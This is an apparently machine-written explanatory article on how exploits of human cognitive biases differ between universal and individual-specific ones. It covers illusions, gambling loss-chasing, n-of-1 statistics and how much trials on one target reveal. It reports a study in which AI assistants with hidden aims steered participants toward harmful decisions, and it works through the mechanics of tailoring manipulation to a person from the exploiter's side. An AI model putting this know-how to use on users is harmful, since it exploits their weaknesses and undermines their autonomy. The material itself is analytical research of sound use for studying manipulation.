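# Universal and individual-specific exploits of human cognitive vulnerabilities

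## What makes an exploit universal or individual-specific

People make predictable errors in perception, judgment and choice, and others can trigger these errors on purpose. Shops price goods at $9.99 because buyers see the price as closer to $9 than to $10. In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar named this sort of practice "market manipulation". A firm needs only general psychology to do this, because it can learn of the weakness from research on strangers and count on it in most of its customers. *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) argued that firms that record what each customer does online could also uncover "consumer frailty at an individual level". That would require knowledge of the particular customer, and it is unclear how much of this firms could infer from data about other people and how much they could learn only by observing or testing that customer.

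A *cognitive vulnerability* is a pattern of perception, judgment or choice that a person would not endorse on reflection and that someone else can trigger. An *exploit* is an input or sequence of inputs that uses such a vulnerability to produce a response the exploiter wants. A *universal exploit* moves nearly everyone in the same direction, though not by the same amount. An *individual-specific exploit* works on one person or a small minority and has no effect, or the opposite effect, on most others.

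### Exploiting a weakness and giving reasons

Much influence involves no exploit. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence in which the persuader offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they withstand the listener's scrutiny. An exploit can succeed without withstanding that scrutiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon describing an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The two descriptions carry the same information, so neither gives a reason that the other lacks. A patient who noticed that only the wording differed would probably not want to have chosen because of it.

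The definition of an exploit above does not require secrecy, although many writers say that manipulation has to be hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), for example, defines online manipulation as covert influence that works by targeting a person's "decision-making vulnerabilities". The definition here leaves secrecy out because of a good objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is that people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation even though they happen in plain view. It is closer to the philosopher Joel Rudinow's 1978 account, in which a manipulator either deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness. It also fits the contrast in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, where rational persuasion is distinguished by people "authentically endors[ing]" their new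 beliefs.

Endorsement on reflection is hard to observe, however, and most experiments do not measure it. Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief and behaviour in 10,101 people and called the result "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy, since some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. Purchase records also don't show whether a choice was a mistake. Calo points out that a young investor can sensibly take risks that an older one should avoid, so the same trade may be a mistake for one customer and not for another. Identifying a mistake can therefore require knowledge of the particular person.

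### An illusion and a gambler

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, first described in 1889, two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outward like the arms of a Y. The line with the open fins looks longer to almost anyone, even after they have watched someone measure both lines.

The size of the illusion varies. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, revisit tests that the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers ran around 1900. Every Murray Islander he tested in the Torres Strait saw the illusion, but less strongly than English adults did. In India, he found that the effect was weaker among the Toda than among the English, and stronger among the Urális and Sholagas. Researchers in the 1960s reported that a few peoples, such as the San of southern Africa, hardly saw the illusion at all. Amir and Firestone consider that evidence inconsistent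 and think the illusion almost certainly does not depend on culture, although researchers still dispute how widespread other illusions are.

Someone can exploit a weakness like this one without any information about the viewer. Calo gives a similar commercial example, an experiment in which a redesigned progress bar made a wait seem 11% shorter. A designer could choose such a bar once and show it to every customer.

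Now take a gambler who cannot stop after a loss. Psychologists call it *loss-chasing* when a player goes on, or plays harder, to win back what has gone, and they treat it as a defining feature of gambling disorder. Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues (2022), in *Winning and losing in online gambling*, looked for it in the records of 2,713 players of an online dice game, more than 10 million rounds in all. They compared how often each player ended a session after a loss and after a win with that player's usual rate of stopping. Heavy players stopped at 1.24 times their usual rate after a loss and at 0.17 times after a win. For light players the figures were 1.21 and 0.25. So the average player quits after losing and stays after winning. The records held no account balances, and some of those stops may come from players who had simply run out of money, but the gap is very large. (Players did play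 faster after a loss, placing their first dice sooner once the next round had begun, which Chen and colleagues read as a possible urge to continue.)

A firm that knew only this average would wrongly expect a person who cannot stop playing to quit after a loss. Knowing that someone plays heavily would not help much either, because heavy players as a group show the same pattern as light ones.

How rare the weakness is depends a good deal on how it is measured. Chen and colleagues cite rates of problem gambling between 0.1% and 5.8% in different countries. However, *Loss-Chasing, Alexithymia, and Impulsivity in a Gambling Task* describes an experiment in which 70 of 203 people (34%) kept playing a game until they had lost all their money, and in a survey 59.6% of all gamblers reported chasing losses at some point. Occasional chasing is common, but the inability to stop is what makes the example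 individual-specific, and a questionnaire only about chasing will not isolate that inability.

### Degrees of universality

Other cases fall between the illusion and the gambler, and they are hard to tell apart from an average alone. The *average effect* of an input is the mean change it produces across a population. *Between-person variation* is how much the true effect differs from person to person, excluding random measurement noise. For example, three quite different weaknesses could explain an advertisement that raises what people will pay by $1 on average. It may add $1 for everybody, add $100 for one person in a hundred and nothing for the rest, or add $11 for half the population and subtract $9 for the other half.

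In the strictest sense, a universal exploit has the same effect on everyone. Clean examples are hard to find, and this kind of universality is mainly used as an assumption, which people make when they apply an average effect to a stranger without adjustment. The Müller-Lyer illusion is universal in a weaker sense, because the effect has the same direction for nearly everyone but varies in size. Nearly all universal exploits are probably universal in this weaker sense.

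For some exploits, even the direction of the effect differs between people. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, repeatedly exposed the same people to a set of influence strategies to estimate each strategy's effect on each person. Strategies with a clearly positive average effect had negative estimates for many participants. Noise alone will push some estimates below zero, but the pattern recurred in a second experiment spread over three weekly sessions, and passing moods could not explain it. The most individual-specific effects exist only in a rare minority, so the average effect may be too small to notice.

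Any of the last few cases can produce a null result. According to *Chasing among older-aged gamblers*, most experiments find that earlier wins or losses make no difference to whether people keep betting. That study randomly assigned each participant to a winning, losing or neutral condition. Because each person experienced only one condition, this design can't distinguish a population that ignores losses from one in which losses make some people keep betting and others stop.

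A claim about "nearly everyone" also needs to specify the population. Akbulut and colleagues ran their studies in the United States, Britain and India and found significant differences between the countries, so a direction that holds across one population needs checking in others.

### Three sources of knowledge

An exploiter can learn about a target from three kinds of information. *Population data* are records of how other people responded. A *profile* contains facts about the target, such as age, personality scores or past writing, that are not responses to the exploit. *Interaction data* are the target's own responses to the exploiter's successive inputs.

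Calo's account of how firms could use their records touches on each of these. A firm could search millions of transactions for places where customers depart from typical behaviour to the firm's advantage, and note whether they do so only in the morning, say, or only in airports. This uses population data, and Calo expects it to reveal far more weaknesses than the several dozen that laboratory research has documented. The retailer Target reportedly used customer profiles, working out from purchase histories which customers were pregnant and sending them advertisements for baby goods. A firm could also model each customer separately and record the circumstances in which that customer behaved unexpectedly. Those records are interaction data if the firm's own offers prompted the behaviour. Calo was writing in 2014 about what might become possible, and offered no measurements of how well any of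 it worked.

A profile is useful only if someone has already found, by studying other people, that a given trait goes with a given response. That link may be weak. In Kaptein and Eckles's experiments, personality measures explained only a small part of the differences in how people responded.

An exploiter may need to find out both that a weakness exists and who has it. Records of other gamblers can show that some people cannot stop after a loss, but not whether the next customer is one of them. If only one person has a weakness, other people's records won't show that it exists.

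The table sets out what each source can offer in principle. How much it yields in practice is a matter for experiment.

| Effect of the input | Population data | Profile | Interaction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in everyone | Enough to find the weakness and predict its size | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| Same direction, different size | Enough to find it; gives only a typical size for the target | Helps if some trait predicts size | Gives the target's own size, after enough trials |
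| Different directions | Gives an average that may be wrong in sign for the target | Helps if some trait predicts direction | Shows the target's own direction |
| Present in a rare minority only | May show that the weakness exists; no help if the minority is one person | Helps if the minority has a known mark | Needed where there is no known mark |

An input is *tailored* if the exploiter chooses it to fit the target's profile before seeing any response, and *adaptive* if the exploiter changes it during the exchange based on the target's responses. Engineers make a related distinction between an *open-loop* adversary, which fixes its inputs without seeing the target's responses, and a *closed-loop* adversary, which uses them. Only a closed-loop adversary can produce the inputs in the last column of the table.

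### Why a person is harder to search than a computer model

An attacker with a copy of an image classifier can test a million variants of a picture on it overnight, and the model will not change between tests. Exploits found this way sometimes *transfer*, meaning that an exploit found on one model or person also works on another person. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, reports that pictures altered to mislead vision models also bias human viewers slightly. He is more worried about video and text fitted to "my particular brain" using a history of online activity. The pictures provide little evidence about that worry because nobody fitted them to any one viewer. They show a weak effect on people in general, and an attacker who wanted to target one person would have to test variants on that person.

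Someone looking for an exploit specific to one person can't try a thousand approaches on a thousand copies of that person and keep the best. Answers also come slowly. A commenter on *ironing out the squiggles*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about training AI systems on human judgments, saying that asking people directly is slow and expensive for methods that need many examples. Kaptein and Eckles needed repeated exposures to estimate individual effects for a handful of strategies.

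Even a long record can contain few useful trials. The light players in Chen and colleagues' data averaged about 320 rounds each, but fewer than six sessions. Each session ends only once, so anyone trying to learn when one of these players stops would have about six events to go on. Heavy players averaged 64 sessions, though a small number of very heavy players pull that average up.

No one can return a person to the state they were in before the first attempt. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 233 people talked through three decisions with an AI assistant, which had a hidden aim for some of them. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of those with a manipulative assistant said, without being asked about hidden motives, that they had noticed signs of one. That rose to 28.9% when the assistant also had a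 list of psychological tactics, and no one with a neutral assistant reported any signs. The assistant with the tactics moved people to harmful choices about as often as the one with only a hidden aim, so lost trust may have offset any benefit from the tactics, though the trial did not test that.

Memory can also help the exploiter. In the emotional scenarios, participants became somewhat more likely to move to a harmful option with each decision. The evidence for this is weak (P = 0.06), but if the effect is real, people were growing used to the assistant. Whether memory helps or hinders the exploiter, it slightly changes the target between the first trial and the second, so an exploiter who tries two approaches on one person cannot easily tell whether a difference in results comes from the approach or the order.

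One of two substitutes for testing the target directly is to simulate the person, for instance with a *digital twin*, a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. An exploiter can copy and reset a simulation at will, but an exploit found this way must also work on the real person. Akbulut and colleagues are doubtful about simulated users in general, because manipulation depends on the interaction between two parties and a test is only as good as its simulation of the target. Sabour and colleagues add that simulated users lack the changing beliefs and emotions, and the sense of something at stake, that make real people more or less susceptible. Neither group measured how much is lost by testing on a simulation instead of a person.

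The other substitute is to observe the person over long use and treat ordinary events as the trials. Gambling sites already record such events, and because wins and losses in a dice game are largely random, these records approximate an experiment. The analyst still has to decide what to look for. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* notes that the standard American psychiatric manual lists chasing losses as a symptom without specifying how much a player must lose, or over what period. Some researchers have instead used proxies, such as the ratio of a player's largest deposit in three months to their first deposit after registering. But a player might have a large ratio because they cannot stop, or because they cautiously deposited five euros at first and then found that they liked the game.

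## Theory: what data about other people can reveal about one person

Doctors face a problem similar to the exploiter's. A doctor may know from a trial on other people that a drug works on average, but still has to guess what it will do for a particular patient. Medical statisticians have worked out much of what data about other people can add to that guess, and most of their results also apply to exploits.

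### The three parts of a person's response

Take one input, such as an advertisement, and one target. The target's *true effect* is the change the advertisement would produce in them on average over an unlimited number of trials. It splits into three parts:

true effect = average effect + part predictable from the profile + personal remainder

The second part is the difference between people with the target's profile and people in general. The remainder is the difference between the target and other people with the same profile.

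By showing the advertisement to a random half of a group of strangers, experimenters can estimate its average effect. If they also record everyone's profile, they can estimate the average effect for people with a given profile, which statisticians call a *conditional average treatment effect*. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, warns that many researchers present this average as an individual effect. The paper works through a simple case in which an unrecorded trait alters people's responses, so that a person's own effect can have the opposite sign to the average for their profile.

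Records about other people cannot reveal the remainder, however many there are. Among people who share a profile, the remainders average zero by definition, so more records only improve the estimate of the first two parts.

As an invented example, suppose the advertisement raises people's stated likelihood of buying by an average of 5 points out of 100. The true effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a single trial measures one person's effect with noise that has a standard deviation of 20 points. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, give a formula for the error of a prediction based only on other people. After one trial on each of 100 strangers, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 4.5 points. After a million strangers it is 4.0, and adding more will not reduce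 it further.

A profile can lower that floor. The variance between people here is 4², or 16. If the profile explains 20% of it, that accounts for 3.2 and leaves 12.8, so the typical miss falls to 3.6 points. A richer profile would explain more of the variance, and *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022) suggests looking for the missing traits when people with the same profile still differ a lot. But a trait can help only if the exploiter has recorded it and enough other people share it to reveal its link with the response.

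Whether population data can show how large remainders tend to be depends on the experiment. If each participant either sees the advertisement or doesn't, the experiment can't measure any one person's effect, and *Beyond Conditional Averages* explains that such data cannot determine how much individual effects vary. The data do give a minimum, because individual effects must vary at least as much as the averages for different profiles do, as *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends* (2026) notes. In the example, the minimum is 3.2 and the true figure is 16. Experimenters who test each participant many times can estimate the full spread. An exploiter with their results would know how wrong a prediction about the target is likely to be, but not whether it is too high or too low.

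If true effects follow a normal distribution, zero lies 1.25 standard deviations below the average and about 11% of people respond in the reverse direction. The profile would identify very few of them, because its predictions have a standard deviation of only 1.8 points and so are negative for only about one person in 400.

The 11% depends on the bell curve, though. An average of 5 and a standard deviation of 4 would also fit a population in which 61% of people respond by 8.2 points and the rest don't respond at all, with nobody reversing. In *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, Rouder and Haaf (2021) offer a test for reversals that compares a model allowing true effects of either sign with one allowing only positive effects. They cite work in which a minority of people showed a real reversal of the truth effect, the tendency to believe repeated statements.

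### How much weight the target's own responses deserve

Once the exploiter has run some trials on the target, there are two estimates to combine. The prediction from the profile misses by the remainder, which has variance v. The average of n trials misses by noise, which has variance s²/n, where s² is the noise variance of one trial. Let w be the weight on the trials and 1 − w the weight on the prediction. The two errors are independent, so the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

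(1 − w)²·v + w²·s²/n

This is smallest when (1 − w)·v = w·s²/n, and solving for w gives

w = n·v/(n·v + s²)

Araujo and colleagues reach the same weight by starting with a belief about a new patient based on other patients' results, then updating it with the new patient's own data. This method is called *empirical Bayes*. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) describes it as a compromise between direct evidence about a case and indirect evidence from related cases.

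In the worked example v is 12.8 and s² is 400.

| Trials on the target | Weight on those trials | Typical miss, both sources combined | Typical miss, target's trials alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.6 | no estimate |
| 1 | 0.03 | 3.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 31 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

With up to about 31 trials, an exploiter who relied only on the target's own responses would do worse than one who went by the profile without testing the target. Similarly, *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) reports that the average of all participants can predict a patient's pain score or cholesterol level better than a single earlier measurement of that patient.

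The formula's estimate adjusts slowly when a person is unusual. If a target with an average profile has a true effect of −3, and their trials average exactly −3, the estimate starts at 5, is still about 1 after 31 trials, and turns negative only after about 52.

Araujo and colleagues illustrate the same pull towards the average with simulated data on 12 asthma patients, who each compare two drugs three times. One patient's own results favour the second drug by 348 millilitres of breath and another's by 50, while the average across patients is 189. Combining each patient's own results with the average gives estimates of 218 and 163 for these two patients. Their own results get a weight of only about 0.18, because the simulated patients differ little in their true response.

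Noise on this scale is normal in psychology. *Comparing and exploring modeling solutions to the reliability paradox in conflict tasks* gives 1 to 7 as the typical ratio of true differences between people to trial noise in tests of attention; in the example it is 1 to 5. The best-known of these tests is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word and are slower when the word spells a different colour. Rouder and Haaf put the average slowdown in such tasks at about 50 milliseconds and the noise of a single trial at about 200 milliseconds. In one data set, nine of 121 people appeared to be *faster* when word and ink disagreed, but after a statistical model separated out the noise, it seemed likely that everyone was truly slower.

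A common rule of thumb for studying individual differences is to collect at least 100 trials per person in each condition. *Do Individual Effects Reflect Quantitative or Qualitative Differences in Cognition?* (Schubert, Hagemann and Göttmann, 2021) reports simulations in which moderate to high noise required at least 200. A laboratory can record 200 key presses in an afternoon, but few people make 200 large purchases in their lives. An exploiter interested in large purchases would therefore have to learn from smaller, more frequent decisions and hope that the same weakness affects both.

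### What knowing the person is worth

A better estimate helps the exploiter only if it changes what they do. Suppose they can send either of two messages, A and B, which work equally well on average. The effect of B minus the effect of A varies from person to person, with mean zero and standard deviation d across the population.

An exploiter who sends everyone message A sends half the population the message that works less well on them. With perfect knowledge, the exploiter would send that half B instead, and the effect on each of them would rise by the size of their personal difference. If these differences are normally distributed, their average size is about 0.8·d. Only half the population gets a different message, so the average gain across everyone is about 0.4·d.

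Real predictions are imperfect. If they have a correlation r with the true differences, the part they capture has a standard deviation of r·d. The part they miss is unrelated to the exploiter's choice and averages out. The gain is therefore

gain ≈ 0.4·r·d

With d = 4, predictions with r = 0.2 gain 0.3 points per person, and predictions with r = 0.9 gain 1.4. If each message is worth 5 points on average, these gains are improvements of 6% and 29%.

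An exploiter can raise r by testing messages on the target, but the number of trials needed rises steeply. If each trial is as noisy as before, r = 0.2 takes about two trials of each message, and r = 0.9 takes about 213. A weak profile is therefore about as useful as two rounds of testing, while the larger gain requires an exploiter who can run hundreds of rounds on the target.

The gains also shrink if one message is better on average. Suppose B beats A by 1 point on average. The gain from choosing a message for each person, rather than sending everyone B, then drops from 0.3 points to 0.04 at r = 0.2, because such weak predictions rarely justify sending A. At r = 0.9 it drops from 1.4 points to 1.0. An exploiter who knows little about each person would usually do better to look for a stronger message for everyone. This is one reason to expect little from trials that tailor messages to a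 few facts about the reader.

### Patterns across people and patterns within one person

An exploiter learns what a profile predicts by comparing people with each other, but the patterns found this way may not hold within any single person over time. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) borrows an example about typing. People who type faster make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when they speed up. Someone who wanted to cause typing errors and had only compared typists with each other would mistakenly try to slow the victim down.

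The psychologist Peter Molenaar connected this problem with the concept of ergodicity from physics in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). A process is *ergodic* if it works the same way in everyone and its mean and variance stay constant over time. Only an ergodic process gives the same statistics in a snapshot of many people as in a long record of one. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives height and weight as an example of traits that are close to ergodic, since they rise together both across people and in a growing child.

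Fisher and colleagues checked how often psychological data behave like this, using six studies in which people repeatedly reported their moods or wore heart monitors. In one study, 78 people, some with anxiety or depression, answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days. Depressed mood and loss of pleasure had a correlation of 0.75 across people, but an average correlation of 0.47 within people over time. For fear and avoidance, the figures were 0.46 and 0.23. The within-person correlation also varied considerably between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.23. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that fear and avoidance were negatively correlated in a few participants, who therefore seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

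The paper's main result, that correlations vary two to four times as much among individuals as among groups, is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each "group" was a snapshot of the same participants on one occasion. Pooling 78 people is enough to make such snapshots resemble each other, and pooling more would make them even more alike. Sampling error is a fairer comparison. Each person gave about 130 answers, so a correlation of 0.23 would vary by about 0.08 through chance. Most of the observed spread of 0.23 therefore looks like real differences between people, and it fell only to 0.21 when the researchers removed the dependence between successive answers.

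Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, accept the findings but think the conclusion is too strong. Researchers can often carry a result from groups to individuals once they account for how people differ or change. Random assignment is one way to do this, since it lets them read a treatment effect as the effect within the average person, provided that effects are stable over time. The first term of the decomposition therefore still holds, because an experiment on strangers estimates the input's average effect on them. The typing problem arises for links that an exploiter infers from observing who does what. A shop might notice that its lonelier customers spend more, but it could not conclude from this that a customer will spend more on a lonely evening.

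### Why one response shows so little

Interaction data are about the right person, but they are easy to misread. A customer who ignores a product for a week, sees an advertisement and then buys it may have been about to buy it anyway. Senn describes a medical equivalent, in which a patient enters a trial with a blood pressure of 130/90, takes a drug, and then measures 120/80. The drug may have worked, or her usual pressure may be 125/85 and she had a bad day followed by a good one. The second explanation is especially likely if the trial admitted her because her reading was high. Similarly, an exploiter who approaches people when they are unusually upset will see many of them calm down no matter what he does.

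A control group solves this problem for the average effect, but not for the effect on each individual. Senn imagines a headache trial in which 50% of people on a placebo are free of pain after two hours, compared with 60% of those on paracetamol. The 60% could be people for whom paracetamol always works. Paracetamol could equally work for everyone on 60% of occasions, in which case there is no distinct group of responders to find.

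In one trial, 71 patients each took a lower and a higher dose of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, and 14 to the higher dose only. The other eight responded only to the lower dose, which is hard to explain as a lasting trait of those patients. Senn attributes this to response varying from one occasion to the next. If the trial had compared two different drugs, researchers might have concluded that those eight patients were better suited to the drug they responded to.

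The remedy is a *repeated crossover trial*, in which the same person receives each treatment more than once. In the version that Araujo and colleagues analyse, a patient goes through several cycles and receives both treatments in random order in each, so every cycle yields one comparison. If the comparisons agree across cycles more closely than chance would allow, the patient does respond better to one of the treatments. Doctors can run such a trial on a single person, which they call an *n-of-1 trial*.

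*Submitted for Your Consideration* explains that a crossover trial must repeat treatments within each person to separate individual response from other variation. For this reason, *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* gave every patient four blood-pressure drugs in turn and then repeated two of them. Such designs are rare even in research on individual response. A review of exercise research, *Inter-Individual Heterogeneity in Aerobic Training Adaptations*, found only 15 studies that had used statistical methods to estimate measurement error or variation within a person.

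Even many trials on one day may not reveal anything lasting. *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed* (Hedge, 2021) reanalysed a test of whether people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. Both sessions gave evidence that some people have a true effect in the reverse direction. But for 12 of the 40 participants, the direction of the effect changed between sessions. The average effect was only 15 milliseconds in the first session and 8 in the second, so many people were near zero and noise could easily reverse their measured effect. An exploiter who had sorted these people by their first session would have been wrong about the direction for 30% of them in the second.

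### When trials change the target

An n-of-1 trial works only if the patient returns to the same state between treatments. Araujo and colleagues recommend waiting until the previous treatment has worn off, which may take days for a drug, rather than correcting for leftover effects with statistics. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on psychiatry and chronic pain, questions whether psychological therapies ever wear off fully. The same doubt applies to a persuasion attempt that the target remembers.

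Estimating a fixed true effect is then a mistake. Suppose the target grows tired of the advertisement, so that each showing weakens its effect by 2%. After 31 trials, when the target's own responses would deserve half the weight, 53% of the original effect is left. After 100 trials, 13% is left. As the exploiter gathers more data, the effect keeps weakening, so the early trials overstate how strongly the target responds now.

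Suspicion can stop an exploiter more abruptly, because a single attempt can put the target on guard for good. If each attempt has a 5% chance of doing so, the exploiter has a 20% chance of getting through 31 attempts unnoticed, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 100. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, people noticed the assistant given only a hidden aim at roughly this rate per decision, if they were equally likely to notice it at each of the three decisions. The risk should be much lower for inputs that nobody thinks of as attempts, such as the order of items on a page. An exploiter who can use such inputs can run far more trials than one who has to hold a conversation.

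Learning can also strengthen an effect. A person who gives in a few times may form a habit, in which case the exploiter has partly created the weakness they set out to measure. Testing inputs in random order guards against mistaking a gradual change in the person for a difference between the inputs. It helps little if the person suddenly becomes warier, because that affects how they respond to everything the exploiter tries afterwards.

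Other people's records can also show how quickly people usually tire of an input or grow suspicious of it, so an exploiter can allow for the usual rate. The target's own rate will differ, which adds a second individual difference that these records don't capture. There is less data for estimating this difference than the first, because each person goes through the change only once.

### Weaknesses that few people have

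The formulas above suit weaknesses that everyone has to some degree, but do badly when a few people have a weakness and everyone else lacks it. MATILDA's *Ecological fallacy*, a page on research methods, describes a survey in which 1% of teenagers report a panic attack in the past two weeks. Every teenager might have a 1% chance of an attack in any two weeks, or a few might have attacks often and most never have one. A single survey can't distinguish these possibilities, but repeated surveys of the same teenagers could, because in the second case the same people would keep reporting attacks.

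Population data with repeated observations can thus show that a rare weakness exists and how common it is, if the sample is large enough. A weakness that affects one person in 100 will be missing from 37% of samples of 100 people and from 5% of samples of 300. Rouder and Haaf are not troubled by exceptions this rare, since a theory that held for all but a handful of people would be a great success. But an exploiter, or anyone trying to protect the people affected, may care most about those exceptions.

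A cue can sometimes help show whether the target is one of the few. Hedge cites an experiment that used spider-related words in a variant of the Stroop task. The words slowed people with a spider phobia more than they slowed other people, whose average slowdown was close to zero. Someone who knew of the phobia could have predicted the slowdown without running the test.

Most cues are less reliable. Suppose 90% of people with some weakness show a certain sign, as do 5% of everyone else. If 1% of the population has the weakness, then about 15% of those with the sign have it. The sign makes the weakness much more likely, but most people who show it are still not vulnerable. An exploiter who loses nothing by failing could try everyone who shows the sign.

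A cue also reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the weakness produces an effect of 20 points in people who have it and none in others, with the same noise as before. Without a cue, a tester would need about 15 trials with typical results to be 95% sure that a target has the weakness. If the target shows the cue, the tester would need about nine.

If the effect were 100 points, one trial would be almost enough to identify a susceptible person even without a cue, since noise alone would almost never produce so large a response. An exploiter who relied on the weighting formula would underestimate the effect. The formula assumes a bell curve, on which such people are very rare, so it would shrink a reading of 100 to about 21.

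The 1% estimate and the link with the sign both come from earlier cases in other people. A weakness unique to one person has no such cases, so an exploiter would have no sign to look for and no records to suggest the right input, and would have to find it by chance.

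## Experiments on perception: shared illusions and images fitted to one observer

Memory and suspicion cause less trouble in experiments on perception than in other experiments. An observer can judge hundreds of pictures in an hour and has little reason to become wary of them. Researchers can therefore measure how strong an effect is in each person as well as on average. In one recent experiment, they used such measurements to design pictures for particular viewers.

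### How strongly different people see an illusion

*The BTPI* (Mazuz, Kessler and Ganel, 2023) measured three size illusions in 143 people on two consecutive days. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc ringed by small circles looks larger than an equal disc ringed by large ones. In the Ponzo illusion, converging lines suggest depth, and an object that seems far away looks longer than an equal one that seems near. In the height–width illusion, a rectangle's height affects how wide it looks. Participants chose the larger (or wider) of two objects. Mazuz and colleagues used 144 such choices per illusion each day to work out how much the two objects had to differ to look equal.

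| Illusion | Average difference needed | Standard deviation across people | Correlation between the two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus | 44% | 13 points | 0.85 |
| Ponzo | 45% | 21 points | 0.80 |
| Height–width | 3% | 3.5 points | 0.70 |

The Ebbinghaus illusion varies in strength but is close to universal, since its average lies more than three standard deviations above zero. If scores for the height–width illusion followed a bell curve, about one person in five would see no illusion or the reverse one. A few extreme scores probably inflate that share, but the average alone is not enough to call this illusion universal. The correlations between days show that most of the differences between people are real and last at least overnight.

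The direction of an illusion can depend on the drawing as well as the viewer. Poom (2019), in *Influences of orientation on the Ponzo, contrast, and Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet illusions*, cites work in which the Ponzo illusion grew, then disappeared, and finally reversed as the angle between the converging lines widened. An exploiter using a shared illusion would therefore have to test the exact picture, but could test it on people other than the target.

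### Whether one illusion predicts another

If susceptibility to illusions were a single trait, an exploiter could measure it once and predict a person's response to every illusion. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trait by testing 30 people on 13 illusions. Participants used a mouse to adjust one part of each figure until it seemed to match another. They made only four adjustments per illusion, but nearly all the measurements were consistent when repeated.

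People who were strongly affected by one version of the Ebbinghaus or Ponzo illusion tended to be strongly affected by another version of the same illusion. Susceptibility to two illusions in which dots or barbs vanish from the edge of vision was also correlated. Most other correlations were weak, and measurement noise only partly explained this. *Acute technostress, schizotypal traits, and visual illusion perception in the general population* cites a similar result from an analysis of 17 illusions, in which the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus, Poggendorff and Ponzo illusions each loaded on a separate component.

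Jastrzębowska and colleagues also scanned their participants' brains. The primary visual cortex can be more than three times as large in one person as in another, and earlier studies had reported that people with a larger one saw weaker illusions. One of those studies found a correlation of −0.48 for a Ponzo figure set in a hallway, but Jastrzębowska and colleagues found a correlation of 0.005 for a similar figure. They found one strong correlation, between the size of a different visual area and the tendency to see vertical lines as longer than horizontal ones. However, it was in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted, and it was one of 52 correlations between illusions and the sizes of brain areas.

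Makowski, Te and colleagues (2023), in *A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave 250 people 1,340 quick judgments each, covering ten illusions. The objects always differed, so every question had a right answer, and the surroundings either helped people find it or misled them. Each person's score for an illusion reflected how fast their errors rose as the misleading surroundings grew stronger. A single general factor accounted for 48% of the variance in these scores.

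Sample size explains some of the disagreement. Jastrzębowska and colleagues acknowledge that with 30 people, a correlation below about 0.37 is not statistically significant. Mazuz and colleagues' strongest correlation between illusions, 0.31 for Ponzo and Ebbinghaus, would not have been significant in a sample that small.

The scoring probably matters more. Adjustment tasks measure the size of the illusion fairly directly, whereas error scores also depend on how finely someone can tell sizes apart and how carefully they answer. Scoring the rise in errors, rather than their number, does not remove this problem, because a person with coarse perception responds less sharply to any change in the picture. Mazuz and colleagues measured the ability to tell sizes apart separately from the illusions. Scores for this ability correlated between 0.22 and 0.45 across their three tasks, while those for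 the illusions correlated between 0.07 and 0.31. A shared skill could therefore produce a general factor in error scores even if the illusions had little in common, and Makowski and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. They criticize adjustment tasks for depending on people's reports of their experience, and earlier studies for using too narrow a range of figures.

The two sides' results also differ less than their conclusions do. In a model with one general factor, the implied correlation between two illusions is the product of their loadings on that factor. The loadings that Makowski and colleagues report imply a correlation of 0.42 between the Ponzo and Ebbinghaus illusions, which is not far from 0.31, especially since noise lowers the second figure. The highest implied correlation is 0.63, between the Müller-Lyer and vertical–horizontal illusions, and the average over all pairs is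 about 0.27.

A correlation of 0.27 would reduce the typical error in predicting one illusion from another by only 4%, and a correlation of 0.63 by only 22%. An exploiter who had measured a person on one illusion would therefore know little about most of the others even if the general factor is real, and almost nothing if it is not. They would do better to measure the particular weakness they wanted to use.

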